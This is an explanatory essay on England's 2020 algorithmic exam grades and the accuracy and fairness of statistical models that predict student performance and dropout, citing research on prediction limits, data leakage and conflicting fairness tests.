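The calculated grades lasted four days. Students protested, and Scotland had already abandoned a similar system. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, the practice papers that schools set before the real ones, then suspended them within hours. On 17 August the government and Ofqual dropped the model. Ofqual's *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020) records the decision to award the teachers' grades instead, and its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) notes that students kept the calculated grade where it was higher. At least 37.7% of A-level entries ended up with an A or A*, about one and a half times the share the year before. GCSE results came out on 20 August, after the decision, so those students never received the calculated grades alone. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned the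 following week, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the model had worked as Ofqual designed it to.

The International Baccalaureate, which offers a diploma in many countries, had a milder version of the same problem. It also cancelled its exams in spring 2020, and calculated grades from each student's coursework, her school's prediction, and the school's past record, including how its earlier predictions had compared with results. Many students received lower grades than they expected, and thousands signed a petition. In August the organisation raised some grades and lowered none. Its model had an advantage over Ofqual's, because examiners had marked a piece of each student's own work and a strong piece could raise her grade. But it didn't publish its full formula, so students couldn't check how much their school's record had lowered their grades.

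### How accurate teachers' predictions are

England dropped the model and relied on teachers' estimates, which were also predictions. Ofqual's review of earlier research found that teachers' estimates of grades were right about half the time, too high about a third of the time and too low about a sixth of the time. The correlation between estimates and actual grades was between 0.76 and 0.85. Ofqual took this as a sign that teachers rank their students well. The correlation probably overstates how well they rank students within one class, though, because classmates are more alike than students in general.

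Teachers' predictions look less accurate in university admissions data. Richard Murphy and Gill Wyness's *Minority Report* (2020) found that only 16% of applicants got the A-level points their teachers had predicted, and about three-quarters did worse. This is compatible with teachers getting each grade right half the time, because a student's three grades would then all be right only about one time in eight.

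Even honest and careful teachers can inflate grades. Suppose five students each have an 80% chance of a B and a 20% chance of a C. The best prediction for each is a B, so the teacher predicts five Bs, but on average only four students will get one. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed in 2020 said they had predicted how a student would do on a good day. This makes sense for each student, but the combined predictions give implausible national results.

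Schools also differ in how generously they grade. When teachers set the grades, a student at a strict school can lose a university place to an equally able student at a lenient one. Ofqual's model removed much of that unfairness, but it introduced another kind by judging students partly on other students' results.

### Does a calculated grade wrong the student?

The most interesting objection to the 2020 grades does not depend on how many of them were wrong. It goes as follows:

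1. A grade is a claim about what this student has shown that she knows and can do.
2. The model derived her grade from what other students had done.
3. Making such a claim about her on the strength of other people's results wrongs her.
4. So the model wronged her, even if the exam would have given her the same grade.

It is fair to judge England's 2020 grades as measurements, even if they were forecasts, because the exam boards issued them for people to use as measurements. A defender might argue that the grades could draw on other people's records, as forecasts do, since everybody knew there had been no exam and Ofqual defined the grade as the one a student would most likely have achieved. But Ofqual also wanted the grades to have the same currency as any other year's, and an employer who sees a D in chemistry will take it as a measurement of the student's chemistry.

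The second premise is also partly true of ordinary exams. Each year, exam boards look at how students with similar earlier results have done nationally to decide where to set grade boundaries, so every student's grade depends a little on other people. *Comparing the awarded grades in June 2020 with other calculations* (2020), from the Association of School and College Leaders (ASCL), describes the 2020 model as an adaptation of this approach. But a grade boundary applies equally to everyone who took the paper. Two students with 61 marks get the same grade whether they attend Eton or a struggling comprehensive, and either can do better by writing better answers. Because students sat no exams in 2020, a student could influence her grade only through her place in the ranking, where she could rise only if a classmate fell.

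The third premise is therefore too broad, because it isn't always wrong to let other people's results affect a student's grade. A better version is that it is wrong to let them determine her grade when nothing she has done can outweigh them.

Philosophers of law have argued about a similar case for decades. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Each spectator is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, yet it seems unjust for a court to find him liable on that basis alone. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), argued that such a court lacks evidence with the right causal connection to what this particular person did. The chemistry student is in a similar position, because nothing she did caused three earlier students to fail.

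In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher focus on whether the evidence would have been different if the facts had been different. If all 20 students in the class had learned enough chemistry to pass, the school's past results would have been the same and, given the same GCSEs, so would the prediction of one failure. The model would still have failed whoever came last, even though all 20 would have passed an exam.

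Other philosophers doubt that individual evidence is special. Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) argues that all evidence relies on generalisation. An exam covers only part of a syllabus, and examiners infer that a student who does well on it knows the rest, because such students usually do. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *"We Are All Different"* (2011), argues that treating someone as an individual can only mean using all relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. Benjamin Eidelson's *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) puts more weight on evidence of the choices and efforts a person has made.

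These accounts give different reasons why individual evidence matters, but Ofqual's model does badly on the last two as well, because it made no direct use of the mock exams most students had taken or the coursework many had finished. Ofqual's reason was that schools had set and marked their mocks in different ways and nobody had time to put them on one scale. That is a good reason to give the mocks limited weight, but it's harder to see why it justified giving them no weight beyond their influence on how students were ranked.

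Replacing the model with teachers' grades did not wholly solve this problem. Teachers were predicting too, and in Ofqual's survey of more than 850 teaching staff, the past results of similar students scored over 50 out of 100 as a source of evidence, compared with over 80 for mock exams. Some schools also changed their teachers' grades to fit the school's usual pattern before sending them in, so their students were still partly judged on other people's results. Unlike the model, though, a teacher could depart from the pattern for an exceptional student.

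Greater accuracy on average would not rule out a complaint from a student when there was good evidence that the model had failed in her case. The model would plausibly have matched exam results more often than the teachers did, given how inflated their grades were. That would give a minister choosing one method for 275,000 students a strong reason to use it, and students with strict teachers would have gained. But Ofqual knew which kinds of student the model was likely to get wrong. It owed them a quick way to submit their own work. Instead, it offered an appeal that only the school could make and an autumn exam, held after most university courses had begun.

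The objection to judging students by other students' results is much weaker against schools' dropout warnings. A warning is not a record of what a student has shown, and it normally leads to an offer of help. But the objection would apply to a college that rejected an applicant because students from her school tended to drop out.

### Where England stands in 2026

England has not calculated grades this way again. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, teachers decided the grades from students' work, with no formula to overrule them. Ofqual and the Department for Education have since advised schools to keep evidence of students' performance, such as mocks taken under exam conditions, in case exams are cancelled again. Any emergency grades would then be based on each student's own work, which answers the central objection, but some schools would still grade more generously than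 others.

In April 2024, Ofqual said that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work, though they may explore other uses, such as checking the quality of human marking. That rule probably still applied to the summer 2026 exams. AI marking raises a different issue from the 2020 model. Essay-marking software learns from other students' essays, much as a new examiner learns from marked examples, but it judges the student's own essay, so she can get a better mark by writing a better one. The main worries are whether the marks are accurate and whether anyone can explain them.

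Universities still make offers based largely on teachers' predicted grades, because most applicants apply months before their exams. The government considered delaying offers until after results but dropped the idea in 2022. The predictions are provisional, since offers usually depend on the grades students go on to earn. That limits the damage from an inflated prediction, but one that is too low can do more harm, because a student may never apply to a university that would have taken her.

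## How accurately student performance can be predicted

Teachers in England predict only about half of grades correctly, and some prominent critics doubt that better software could predict them accurately. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write in *AI Snake Oil* that predictive AI "often does not work at all" and that many of its flaws are inherent. They imagine three defendants with the same age, criminal record and family history. One feels deep remorse, another is innocent and the third is keen to offend again, but a model that sees only those details gives all three the same risk score.

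Narayanan said in Princeton University's *AI hope versus hype* (2023) that AI was not getting better at predicting the future. He was still sceptical when Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed him for *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*. His criticism concerns high-stakes predictions about people and largely exempts generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that systems that make decisions about people by predicting their outcomes are illegitimate by default unless the developer shows how they avoid a list of common flaws. According to a newsletter article about the paper, AI as Normal Technology's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, the researchers tested seven criticisms on eight real systems and found that every criticism applied to every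 system. They had picked the eight most consequential of 47, though, so the result is weaker evidence about a dropout warning that leads to a chat with a counsellor.

### Ranking students and foretelling one student's future

A model may be good at sorting students by risk and still be unable to predict what will happen to any one of them. For example, if a model correctly gives ten students in a class of 20 a 70% risk of failing and the other ten a 10% risk, then on average seven of the high-risk students and one of the low-risk students will fail. The model cannot identify in advance which of the high-risk students will pass.

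Researchers usually measure ranking with AUC ("area under the curve"), also called the c-statistic. Eight students in the class fail and twelve succeed, which makes 96 pairs of one failing and one successful student. The failing student has the higher score in 63 pairs, the two tie in 30, and the successful student has the higher score in 3. Ties count half, so the AUC is (63 + 15) ÷ 96, or 0.81, which most researchers would call good.

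R² measures how close the predictions come to what happened. It compares the model's squared errors with those of a lazy forecaster who predicts the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of the lazy forecaster's squared errors)

If four students earn grade averages of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0, predicting the mean of 3.0 for each student gives a total squared error of 2.5. A model that predicts 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5 has a total squared error of 0.5, which is 80% less, so its R² is 0.8. Perfect predictions have an R² of 1. On new students, R² can fall below 0 if the model does worse than predicting the average.

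For the class of 20, R² is 0.38 if a fail counts as 1 and a pass as 0. The same predictions score 0.81 on the other measure, and much of the disagreement over whether prediction "works" comes from people quoting different measures.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The sceptics' best evidence about individuals comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest. It used data from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, tested the children and visited their homes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest and its results. Narayanan was one of the paper's many co-authors.

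The organisers gave each team 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also supplied six outcomes from age 15, including the child's grade average, for half of the families. The teams had to predict those outcomes for the other families, and the organisers judged the final entries on families whose outcomes no team had seen. Because 160 teams took part and chose their own methods, one researcher's lack of skill could not explain a poor result.

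The best entries reached an R² of about 0.2 for material hardship and grades (0.19 for grades), and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, such as eviction. For grades, the winning model's mean squared error was therefore 81% as large as that from predicting the average grade for every student. Its typical error, the square root of that figure, was 90% as large.

A much simpler model did nearly as well. It used four facts that an expert had chosen: the mother's race, marital status and education when the child was born, and a measure at age nine of the outcome or something close to it. It beat many of the 160 entries. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. The biggest errors tended to be for children with unusually high or low grades, and schools most want to find the children with very low grades.

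The contest doesn't show how accurately a school could predict its students' performance, and Salganik and colleagues acknowledge that their result is limited to one setting. The children reported their own grades, and contestants had to predict those grades six years ahead from data that stopped at age nine. A high school can base its predictions on students' marks from the previous term.

### Why the predictions failed

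To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, conducted 114 interviews with members of 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades the best model had predicted badly. Each lead interviewer knew neither the child's predicted grade nor the actual one.

Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and normally worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him, but that term he had moved to the basement and often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. Bella's father died after the researchers had collected their data on her childhood, and she later dropped out. In a survey at age nine, Hennessey had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four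 options. The researchers learned from the interview that there had been physical fights and calls to the police.

Lundberg and colleagues fit such cases into a standard formula for the expected squared error:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(f(X) − m(X))²]

- Y is the student's actual outcome, and X is everything the data record about her.
- f(X) is the model's prediction.
- m(X) is the true average outcome of all students with exactly the same record.
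- E means the average over students (and over the samples a model might learn from).

The gap between Y and m(X) produces *irreducible error*, because students with identical records have different lives. No algorithm can shrink this error without different data. The gap between f(X) and m(X) produces *learning error*, which arises because the training data include too few students to estimate the true averages accurately. More students reduce learning error. More facts about each student reduce irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the model has more to estimate. With 1,000 facts, a model that considers each fact and each pair of facts has 500,500 quantities to estimate, while the Challenge supplied known grades for at most 2,121 children.

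This is a good argument that better software alone won't make long-range forecasts accurate. But the interviews can't show how much of the error is irreducible, because almost any teenager's life contains an event that would explain a bad term. Lundberg and colleagues also name two kinds of task that may be easier, those with a very short horizon and those where an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value. They consider these exceptions in policy and social science, but they are common in schools. Charles's teachers could have seen his marks falling that autumn, even though nobody could have foreseen the basement when he was nine.

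Long-range forecasts have continued to perform poorly. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment with thousands of models for each outcome. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and the winning models were little better than an extremely simple benchmark.

Dutch research on births suggests that far more data does not guarantee accurate forecasts either. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Perdomo, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) turned Dutch population records into written life histories of 6 million people and trained a language model on them to predict who would have a child. It beat a simple demographic benchmark. But in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), the language model scored 0.57 on F1, while a conventional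 model using about 100 hand-picked variables scored 0.59. F1 combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that were predicted.

### Essays written at age eleven

A study of British children gives more reason for optimism about long-range forecasts. In 1969 the National Child Development Study, which follows people born in one week of 1958, asked its eleven-year-olds to write a short essay imagining their lives at 25. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) used a language model to convert the essays into numbers, then used those numbers to predict how far each child would get in education by age 33.

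| Information used | R² for education at 33 |
|---|---|
| Family background | 0.18 |
| Genetic scores | 0.19 |
| Essay | 0.26 |
| Teachers' ratings at age 11 | 0.29 |
| Essay, ratings and genetic scores together | 0.38 |

The family-background model resembles the Challenge's simple benchmark and did about as well, so the improvement seems to come from better information. This is evidence against the view that prediction cannot improve. The R² of 0.38 over 22 years is double what the best Challenge team achieved over six years, although the outcomes and samples differ and the Challenge's data also included test scores and a teacher survey.

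The combined model still leaves 62% of the variation unexplained, and its typical error is 79% of the error from predicting the average for every student. Teachers' checkbox ratings were slightly more accurate than the language model's predictions from essays, and they cost little to collect. Wolfram also cautions that children born in 1958 may not resemble today's students.

The essays are less useful for predicting other outcomes. *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (Kua, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used the same essays to try to predict symptoms of depression at 23. A simple regression on six childhood facts, including sex, the father's social class and teachers' ratings of behaviour, reached an AUC of 0.737, while the best language model reached 0.670. Adding an essay score to the six facts did not detectably improve the prediction. Two of the language models could estimate the children's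 measured ability from the essays, which may explain why the essays predict education better than depression.

### Simple flags against machine learning

For a school, the practical comparison is between an algorithm and the rule it would otherwise use. In *Identifying Students At Risk Using Prior Performance Versus a Machine Learning Algorithm*, Cattell and Bruch (2021) compared an algorithm with a simple system for the research organisation Mathematica. The simple system flagged students who had already had academic problems. The algorithm used a range of data from inside and outside school to estimate each student's risk of each problem in each quarter.

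When both approaches flagged the same percentage of students, they were about equally accurate. Both caught most of the students who went on to be chronically absent, earn a low grade average or fail a course. The simple system was also cheaper and easier to set up. Mathematica's *Predicting Which Students Are At Risk for Near-Term Academic Problems* adds that Pittsburgh Public Schools had been using the kind of simple system that many other districts use, so the result probably applies well beyond Pittsburgh.

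The algorithm's one real advantage was that it ranked students by risk, while a rule based on past problems only divided them into flagged and unflagged. A district with room for only the riskiest 10% could therefore identify them. Ranking helped most with suspensions, which are rare and hard to predict. Both approaches were less accurate for Black students.

Bird and her co-authors found a similarly small gain from complexity in Virginia's community colleges. Their six models, from ordinary regression to neural networks, had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.90. According to their Education Next article, the best model, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, would correctly classify 681 more students than ordinary regression at a college of 33,000. Better sampling and more detailed records made a bigger difference, raising ordinary regression's AUC from 0.76 to 0.88.

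More troublingly, equally good models picked out different students. Only 60% of the students whom plain regression rated as high-risk were also high-risk according to XGBoost. If a college of 33,000 students called the riskiest tenth, switching from regression to XGBoost would remove about 1,300 of the 3,300 students from the call list. Similar models agreed more, with two of the simpler methods sharing 86% of the students in their riskiest tenth.

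The disagreement between the two lists makes it hard to see a risk score as a fact about the student, like her height. Both lists could still consist mainly of future dropouts, because two-thirds of these students never earned a credential, far more than would fit on a list of 3,300. For a college offering help, the choice between the lists would then be somewhat arbitrary, but most of the students on either list would need the help. The choice would be much harder to defend if a college used the score to turn students away.

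### Leakage, and how to read a claim of 90%

Some published models look far more accurate than these, and one common reason is leakage, which means that a model's inputs contain information nobody would have had on the day of the prediction. Suppose a researcher wants to predict on day 14 of a course who will drop out, and she trains a model on records of a finished course. If she adds up each student's clicks and assignments without first deleting everything after day 14, the totals include work from week ten, which only students who had not dropped out by then could have done.

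Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, measured how much this matters. They used 32,593 student records from Britain's Open University, which teaches mostly online, and counted failing or withdrawing as the bad outcome. For each week they deleted all later records first and then trained several kinds of model on what remained. The best AUCs were:

| Day of the course | Best AUC |
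|---|---|
| 7 | 0.715 |
| 14 | 0.740 |
| 21 | 0.785 |
| 28 | 0.806 |
| 42 | 0.828 |
| 56 | 0.860 |

Deliberately letting later information leak in raised the AUC at day 7 from 0.715 to between 0.967 and 0.970, depending on the model. Most of the increase came from assignments that students had not yet done. Near-perfect forecasts after a week are therefore suspicious.

Even the strict figures may slightly overstate accuracy. The records do not show when students received their marks, so Lê and colleagues assumed that a mark was available as soon as the student submitted the work. They also split students at random, which lets a model learn from classmates on the same run of a course, whereas a college would have to train a model on the previous year's students.

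An accuracy of 90% or more is less impressive if predicting the more common outcome for every student would score almost as high. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (Glandorf, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied 33,133 students at the University of California, Irvine. After the first year, its best model was 90.2% accurate, but predicting that nobody would drop out was 86.9% accurate. The model's AUC was 0.83. Averaged across thresholds, roughly 58% of the students it flagged did drop out, compared with 13% if students were flagged at random, so many flags were still false alarms.

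The other check is which inputs the model used and when the school had them. Sonkhanani and colleagues report 96% accuracy in their abstract, but the highest figure in their tables is 94.6%. They say they predicted second-semester grades from first-semester ones, which would be legitimate, but they don't list the 14 inputs they kept, so a reader cannot rule out leakage.

A valid forecast can also be easy to make, because the outcome may already be under way. Two years after enrolment, the Irvine model's AUC reached 0.91, and by far its most important input was the number of terms in which a student had enrolled. Glandorf and colleagues count a student as a dropout after four consecutive terms away without a degree. Someone who has missed two or three terms is not yet a dropout, but the model is partly detecting a departure that has already begun. The same may be true of the Open University's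 day-56 figure, since a student who has stopped logging in generates few clicks.

### Enough accuracy for what?

Models that use marks and attendance to forecast a few weeks or months ahead rank students much better than chance, so the statement that predictive AI "does not work" is, taken literally, wrong about education. Kelli Bird, who led the Virginia study, writes in *Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (2023) that the types of model colleges use are reasonably accurate at identifying who will eventually succeed. Sceptics have a stronger case about forecasts many years ahead and about the small benefit of complicated software.

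Targeting help may require only a ranking of students by risk. A tutor who takes the ten highest-risk students in the class of 20 will reach seven who are on course to fail, and she doesn't need the model to identify which seven.

In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht replies to the sceptics more broadly, arguing that predictive AI should be compared with human judgement, which is also inconsistent and biased, and that AI usually does better. This is a fair standard, but human judgement does not always do worse. In Wolfram's data the teachers' ratings outperformed the essays, and in Pittsburgh a simple rule matched the algorithm. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check before buying whether the accuracy they can achieve suits the decision, whether a complex model beats a simple one or an expert, and whether any gain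 is worth the cost.

How much accuracy a decision needs depends on the harm of a mistake. Let p be a student's risk of failing, B the good that comes of acting on a student who would fail, and C the harm of acting on one who would have succeeded. Acting does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C)

An unnecessary phone call takes a few minutes and may cause some worry. If a useful call does four times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm, the college should call every student whose risk is above 20%. In the class of 20, that means calling the ten high-risk students, which is worth doing despite three unnecessary calls, provided that the calls help at all.

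If turning away a student who would have graduated is 19 times as bad as admitting one who would not, a college should refuse only applicants whose risk of failing is above 95%. Nobody in the class has a predicted risk near that level, so the college could use the model to choose ten students to phone, but not to refuse anyone a place. The calculation also relies on calibrated scores, and a college that cannot check their calibration should not use them to refuse anybody.

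Refusals are even harder to justify because a college decides on applicants before they have taken a single course, when it knows least about how they will do there. At Irvine, the model's forecasts at enrolment were no more accurate than assuming that nobody would drop out, and Glandorf and colleagues describe using predictions for admissions decisions as a misuse that calls for legislation. A college soon learns that a phone call was mistaken when the student passes, but its records never show that it wrongly refused an applicant, because the applicant had no chance to prove the model wrong.

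## Unequal errors and competing definitions of fairness

A model can be accurate enough on average to be useful and still make more mistakes about some groups of students than others. Critics of predictive AI say that this is common in education and that the errors usually disadvantage Black, Hispanic and poor students. Whether they are right depends partly on the definition of fairness, because researchers use several tests of fairness between groups and a model can pass one but fail another.

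### What each test demands

The simplest test is equal flag rates, or statistical parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Nevada's score fails this test because it flagged a much larger share of Black students than of White students. If a flag is unwelcome, a student in the group flagged more often can complain that the model singles out people like her. But the test does not account for which students go on to fail. If boys fail a course at twice the rate of girls, a school with equal flag rates will either miss struggling boys or bother girls who are doing well. A struggling boy who was missed would have good reason to complain, even though the model meets the test.

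The equal error rates test compares students with the same outcome. It requires the model to wrongly flag the same share of successful students in every group and to miss the same share of failing students in every group. If the false-alarm rate is higher in one group, its successful students can complain that they were more likely to be flagged than equally successful students in another group. Failing students who were never contacted can object if the model would have been more likely to flag them had they belonged to a different group.

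Equal calibration requires scores to be calibrated within each group, not only for the school as a whole. If the school gives help to the students with the highest scores, students whose scores understate their group's risk, like the eastern students in the earlier example, have reason to complain. Predictive parity, a version of this test that applies only to flags, requires the same share of flags to be correct in every group.

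These definitions of fairness sound similar but can conflict, which few people noticed for years. The conflict became famous in 2016 through COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White ones. The company that sold COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races.

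### Why the tests conflict

In the invented school from earlier, 100 of the 1,000 students failed. Those 1,000 students are now group A, and a new group B has 1,000 students, of whom 400 fail. In both groups, the model flags 60% of the students who fail, and 60% of the students it flags do fail.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 100 | 400 |
| Succeed | 900 | 600 |
| Flagged | 100 | 400 |
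| Flagged and fail | 60 | 240 |
| False alarms | 40 | 160 |
| Missed students | 40 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 40% | 40% |
| Share of failing students missed | 40% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.4% | 26.7% |

A student in group B who is going to succeed is six times as likely to get a flag as one in group A. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that some such gap is unavoidable, using an equation that links the four quantities:

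F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

- F is the false-alarm rate.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group that fails.
- v is the share of flags that are right.
- c is the share of failing students whom the model catches.

The equation can be derived by counting students. In a group of N students, pN fail and the model correctly flags cpN of them. These correct flags make up a share v of all flags, so there are cpN × (1 − v)/v wrong flags. Dividing by the (1 − p)N students who succeed gives F. For group A, F is 0.111 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 4.4%. For group B, only the first factor changes, to 0.667, so F is 26.7%.

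The school could lower group B's false-alarm rate to 4.4%, but it would have to give up something else. If the model still caught 60% of failing students in group B, 90% of its flags there would have to be right, compared with 60% in group A, so a counsellor would have reason to take a flag more seriously when the student came from group B. If instead 60% of the flags in group B were still right, the model could catch only 40 of the group's 400 failing students. If the school equalised flag rates by flagging 10% of each group, it would miss at least 300 of those 400 students even if every flag were right.

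The size of the conflict depends on the gap in base rates. If 12% of group B failed instead of 40%, its false-alarm rate would be 5.5%, which is close enough to 4.4% that few people would object.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. It considers three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, failing students have the same average score in both groups, and so do successful students. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

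A little algebra shows why. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of the students who fail and y the average score of those who succeed. Then:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to y = p × (1 − x + y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, this must hold for two different values of p. That is possible only if y and (1 − x + y) are both 0, so x is 1. Every failing student then has a score of 100% and every successful student a score of 0%, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if one of the two exceptions approximately holds.

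### Errors by race in national data

Much of the discussion about colleges draws on *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2023). The paper used a national survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002, limited to those who went to a four-year college. Its models used 27 facts about each student, including grades, family background and type of high school, to predict who would have a bachelor's degree eight years after the expected end of high school. The study trained four common kinds of model on 80% of the students, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 30 random splits. On average the models were right 77% of the time.

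The table shows the results for one of them, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The last column is calculated from the others and is approximate.

| | Did not get a degree | False-alarm rate | Failing students missed | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 28% | 12% | 65% | 47% |
| Asian | 27% | 6% | 73% | 37% |
| Hispanic | 37% | 21% | 28% | 34% |
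| Black | 44% | 19% | 33% | 26% |

Among students who earned a degree, the model wrongly predicted failure for 19% of Black students and 12% of White students. It also wrongly predicted success for about two-thirds of the White students who never graduated. Yet its predictions of failure were correct more often for Black students than for White students. A critic who compares how often graduates were wrongly predicted to fail will say that the model is unfair to Black students, while one who compares how often predictions of failure were wrong will say that it over-flags White students.

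Gándara and colleagues describe their models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, which is true among students who succeeded. Across all students, however, the published rates imply that the random forest's accuracy was roughly 75% for Black students and 73% for White students. The groups differ mainly in the kind of mistake the model makes about them. Results for Black and Hispanic students also varied more from one random split to the next, so a college with few such students could get quite different error rates just by retraining its model.

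No college uses these models, and their data included no college marks. Several earlier studies of real universities also found that models wrongly predicted failure more often for Black, Hispanic or international students, and Wisconsin's dropout warnings had the same kind of gap.

### Who would lose help in Virginia

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about which students are disadvantaged. In their study of Virginia's community colleges, they asked whether Black and White students with the same score had the same chance of success, because colleges usually use the score to offer advice or tutoring to the students at most risk.

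The researchers used ordinary regression to build two models, neither of which took race as an input. One predicted whether a student would earn at least a C in a course. They trained it on 4.4 million course enrolments from 2014 to 2018 and tested it on about 754,000 from 2019. The other predicted whether a student would earn a credential within six years.

The course model overestimated Black students' chances of success. Among the 30% of enrolments with the lowest predicted chance of success, 53.8% of White students passed with a C or better but only 47.2% of Black students did. A college that offered tutoring to that 30% would miss some Black students who were at higher risk than White students on the list. The credential model had a much smaller gap at the same cut-off, 4.1% against 3.4%.

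To measure the effect of this, the researchers simulated a correction. They removed the White student with the highest predicted chance of success from the list of flagged students, added the Black student with the next-highest predicted risk, and repeated the swap until the two flagged groups had the same success rate. For the riskiest tenth of students in the course model, the correction raised the number of flagged Black students by 23.3% and cut the number of flagged White students by 14%. The share of all Black students who were flagged rose from 14.1% to 17.3%.

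The simulation may overstate the problem, because average success rates below a cut-off can differ between groups even when every score is correct. Suppose each flagged student has either a 10% or a 50% chance of passing, and the scores state these chances correctly. If a larger share of the flagged Black students than of the flagged White students have a 10% chance, the Black students' average will be lower, and the simulation will swap students even though no score is wrong. Chouldechova makes the same general point, that well-calibrated scores can fail predictive parity. The direction of the finding is more secure for the course model, because Bird and her co-authors found that White students still did better than Black students within narrow bands of scores.

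In the journal version, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) still concluded that fewer Black students near the cut-off would get help, but revised their findings on how the bias varied. In the credential model, the bias was more than five times as large for the riskiest tenth of students as for the riskiest half. In the course model, it was larger for the riskiest half than for the riskiest tenth.

The 2023 paper also reports the measures that other researchers use. At its standard threshold, the course model flagged 52.4% of the White students who did not complete a course and a larger share of the Black students who did not. Its flags on Black students were also correct more often. From these figures alone, a college might conclude that the model was too pessimistic about Black students and already sent them extra help. Bird and colleagues argue that the comparison should focus on students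 near the cut-off, because changes in their scores affect who gets a tutor. This is the better argument for a college with a fixed number of tutoring places.

Using equal numbers of Black and non-Black students in training did not remove the bias, nor did building separate models for popular courses and programmes. This counts against the common explanation that models are biased against minority students because the data contain too few of them. The bias was more than twice as large for first-term students, for whom the colleges had no earlier marks, as for returning students. Black students were more likely to be in their first term. The colleges' records also seemed to contain less information about what makes Black students succeed.

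Bird and her co-authors suggest collecting more data, such as high school transcripts, but more data doesn't always make a model fairer. *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models* describes a model that predicted grades less well for at-risk students than for lower-risk ones. Adding 33 measures of non-academic skills improved its predictions slightly without making it fairer. At the University of California, Irvine, however, Glandorf and colleagues found that college grades were more informative about dropout for students from disadvantaged backgrounds than for their peers.

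### International students, sex, language and disability

Evidence from Canada shows that a system can overlook the group with better results. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They could not examine the inner workings of the commercial system the college used, so they built a similar one that used information available at enrolment to predict whether a student would complete the programme in the time allowed. After calibrating it, they tested it on 42,138 students.

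| | Flagged | False-alarm rate | Failing students missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic students | 24.4% | 7.9% | 43.8% |
| International students | 8.4% | 1.9% | 56.3% |
| Men | 23.0% | 6.9% | 40.6% |
| Women | 12.2% | 3.4% | 56.1% |
| Under 25 | 21.3% | 6.2% | 43.0% |
| Over 35 | 8.8% | 3.4% | 66.8% |

The published rates imply that about 34% of domestic students and 16% of international students failed to complete, and that about a fifth of the flags were wrong in both groups. This is close to the two-group example, in which the flags are equally reliable but the base rates differ. International students usually succeed, so the model seldom flags them, and it misses more than half of those who fail to complete. McConvey and colleagues describe an imagined student, taking courses in his third language, whom no adviser hears about until he fails to register for the winter term.

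The test data also contained 42 students whose gender was "unknown", a category that combined non-binary students, those who declined to answer and those with missing records. The model raised false alarms about 6 of the 18 who succeeded. That is a far higher rate than for men or women, but with so few students it could easily be chance. (McConvey and Gándara both use "positive" to mean success, so a "false positive" in their papers is a missed student. Chouldechova uses the term for a false alarm.)

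*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examined models that use students' answers to estimate what they have learned, and found gaps in accuracy that differed between datasets. On data from Eedi, an online learning platform, the AUC was about two points lower for pupils who qualified for free school meals, and sex made almost no difference. On data from Britain's Open University, the models were less accurate for women, while disability and neighbourhood poverty made no detectable difference.

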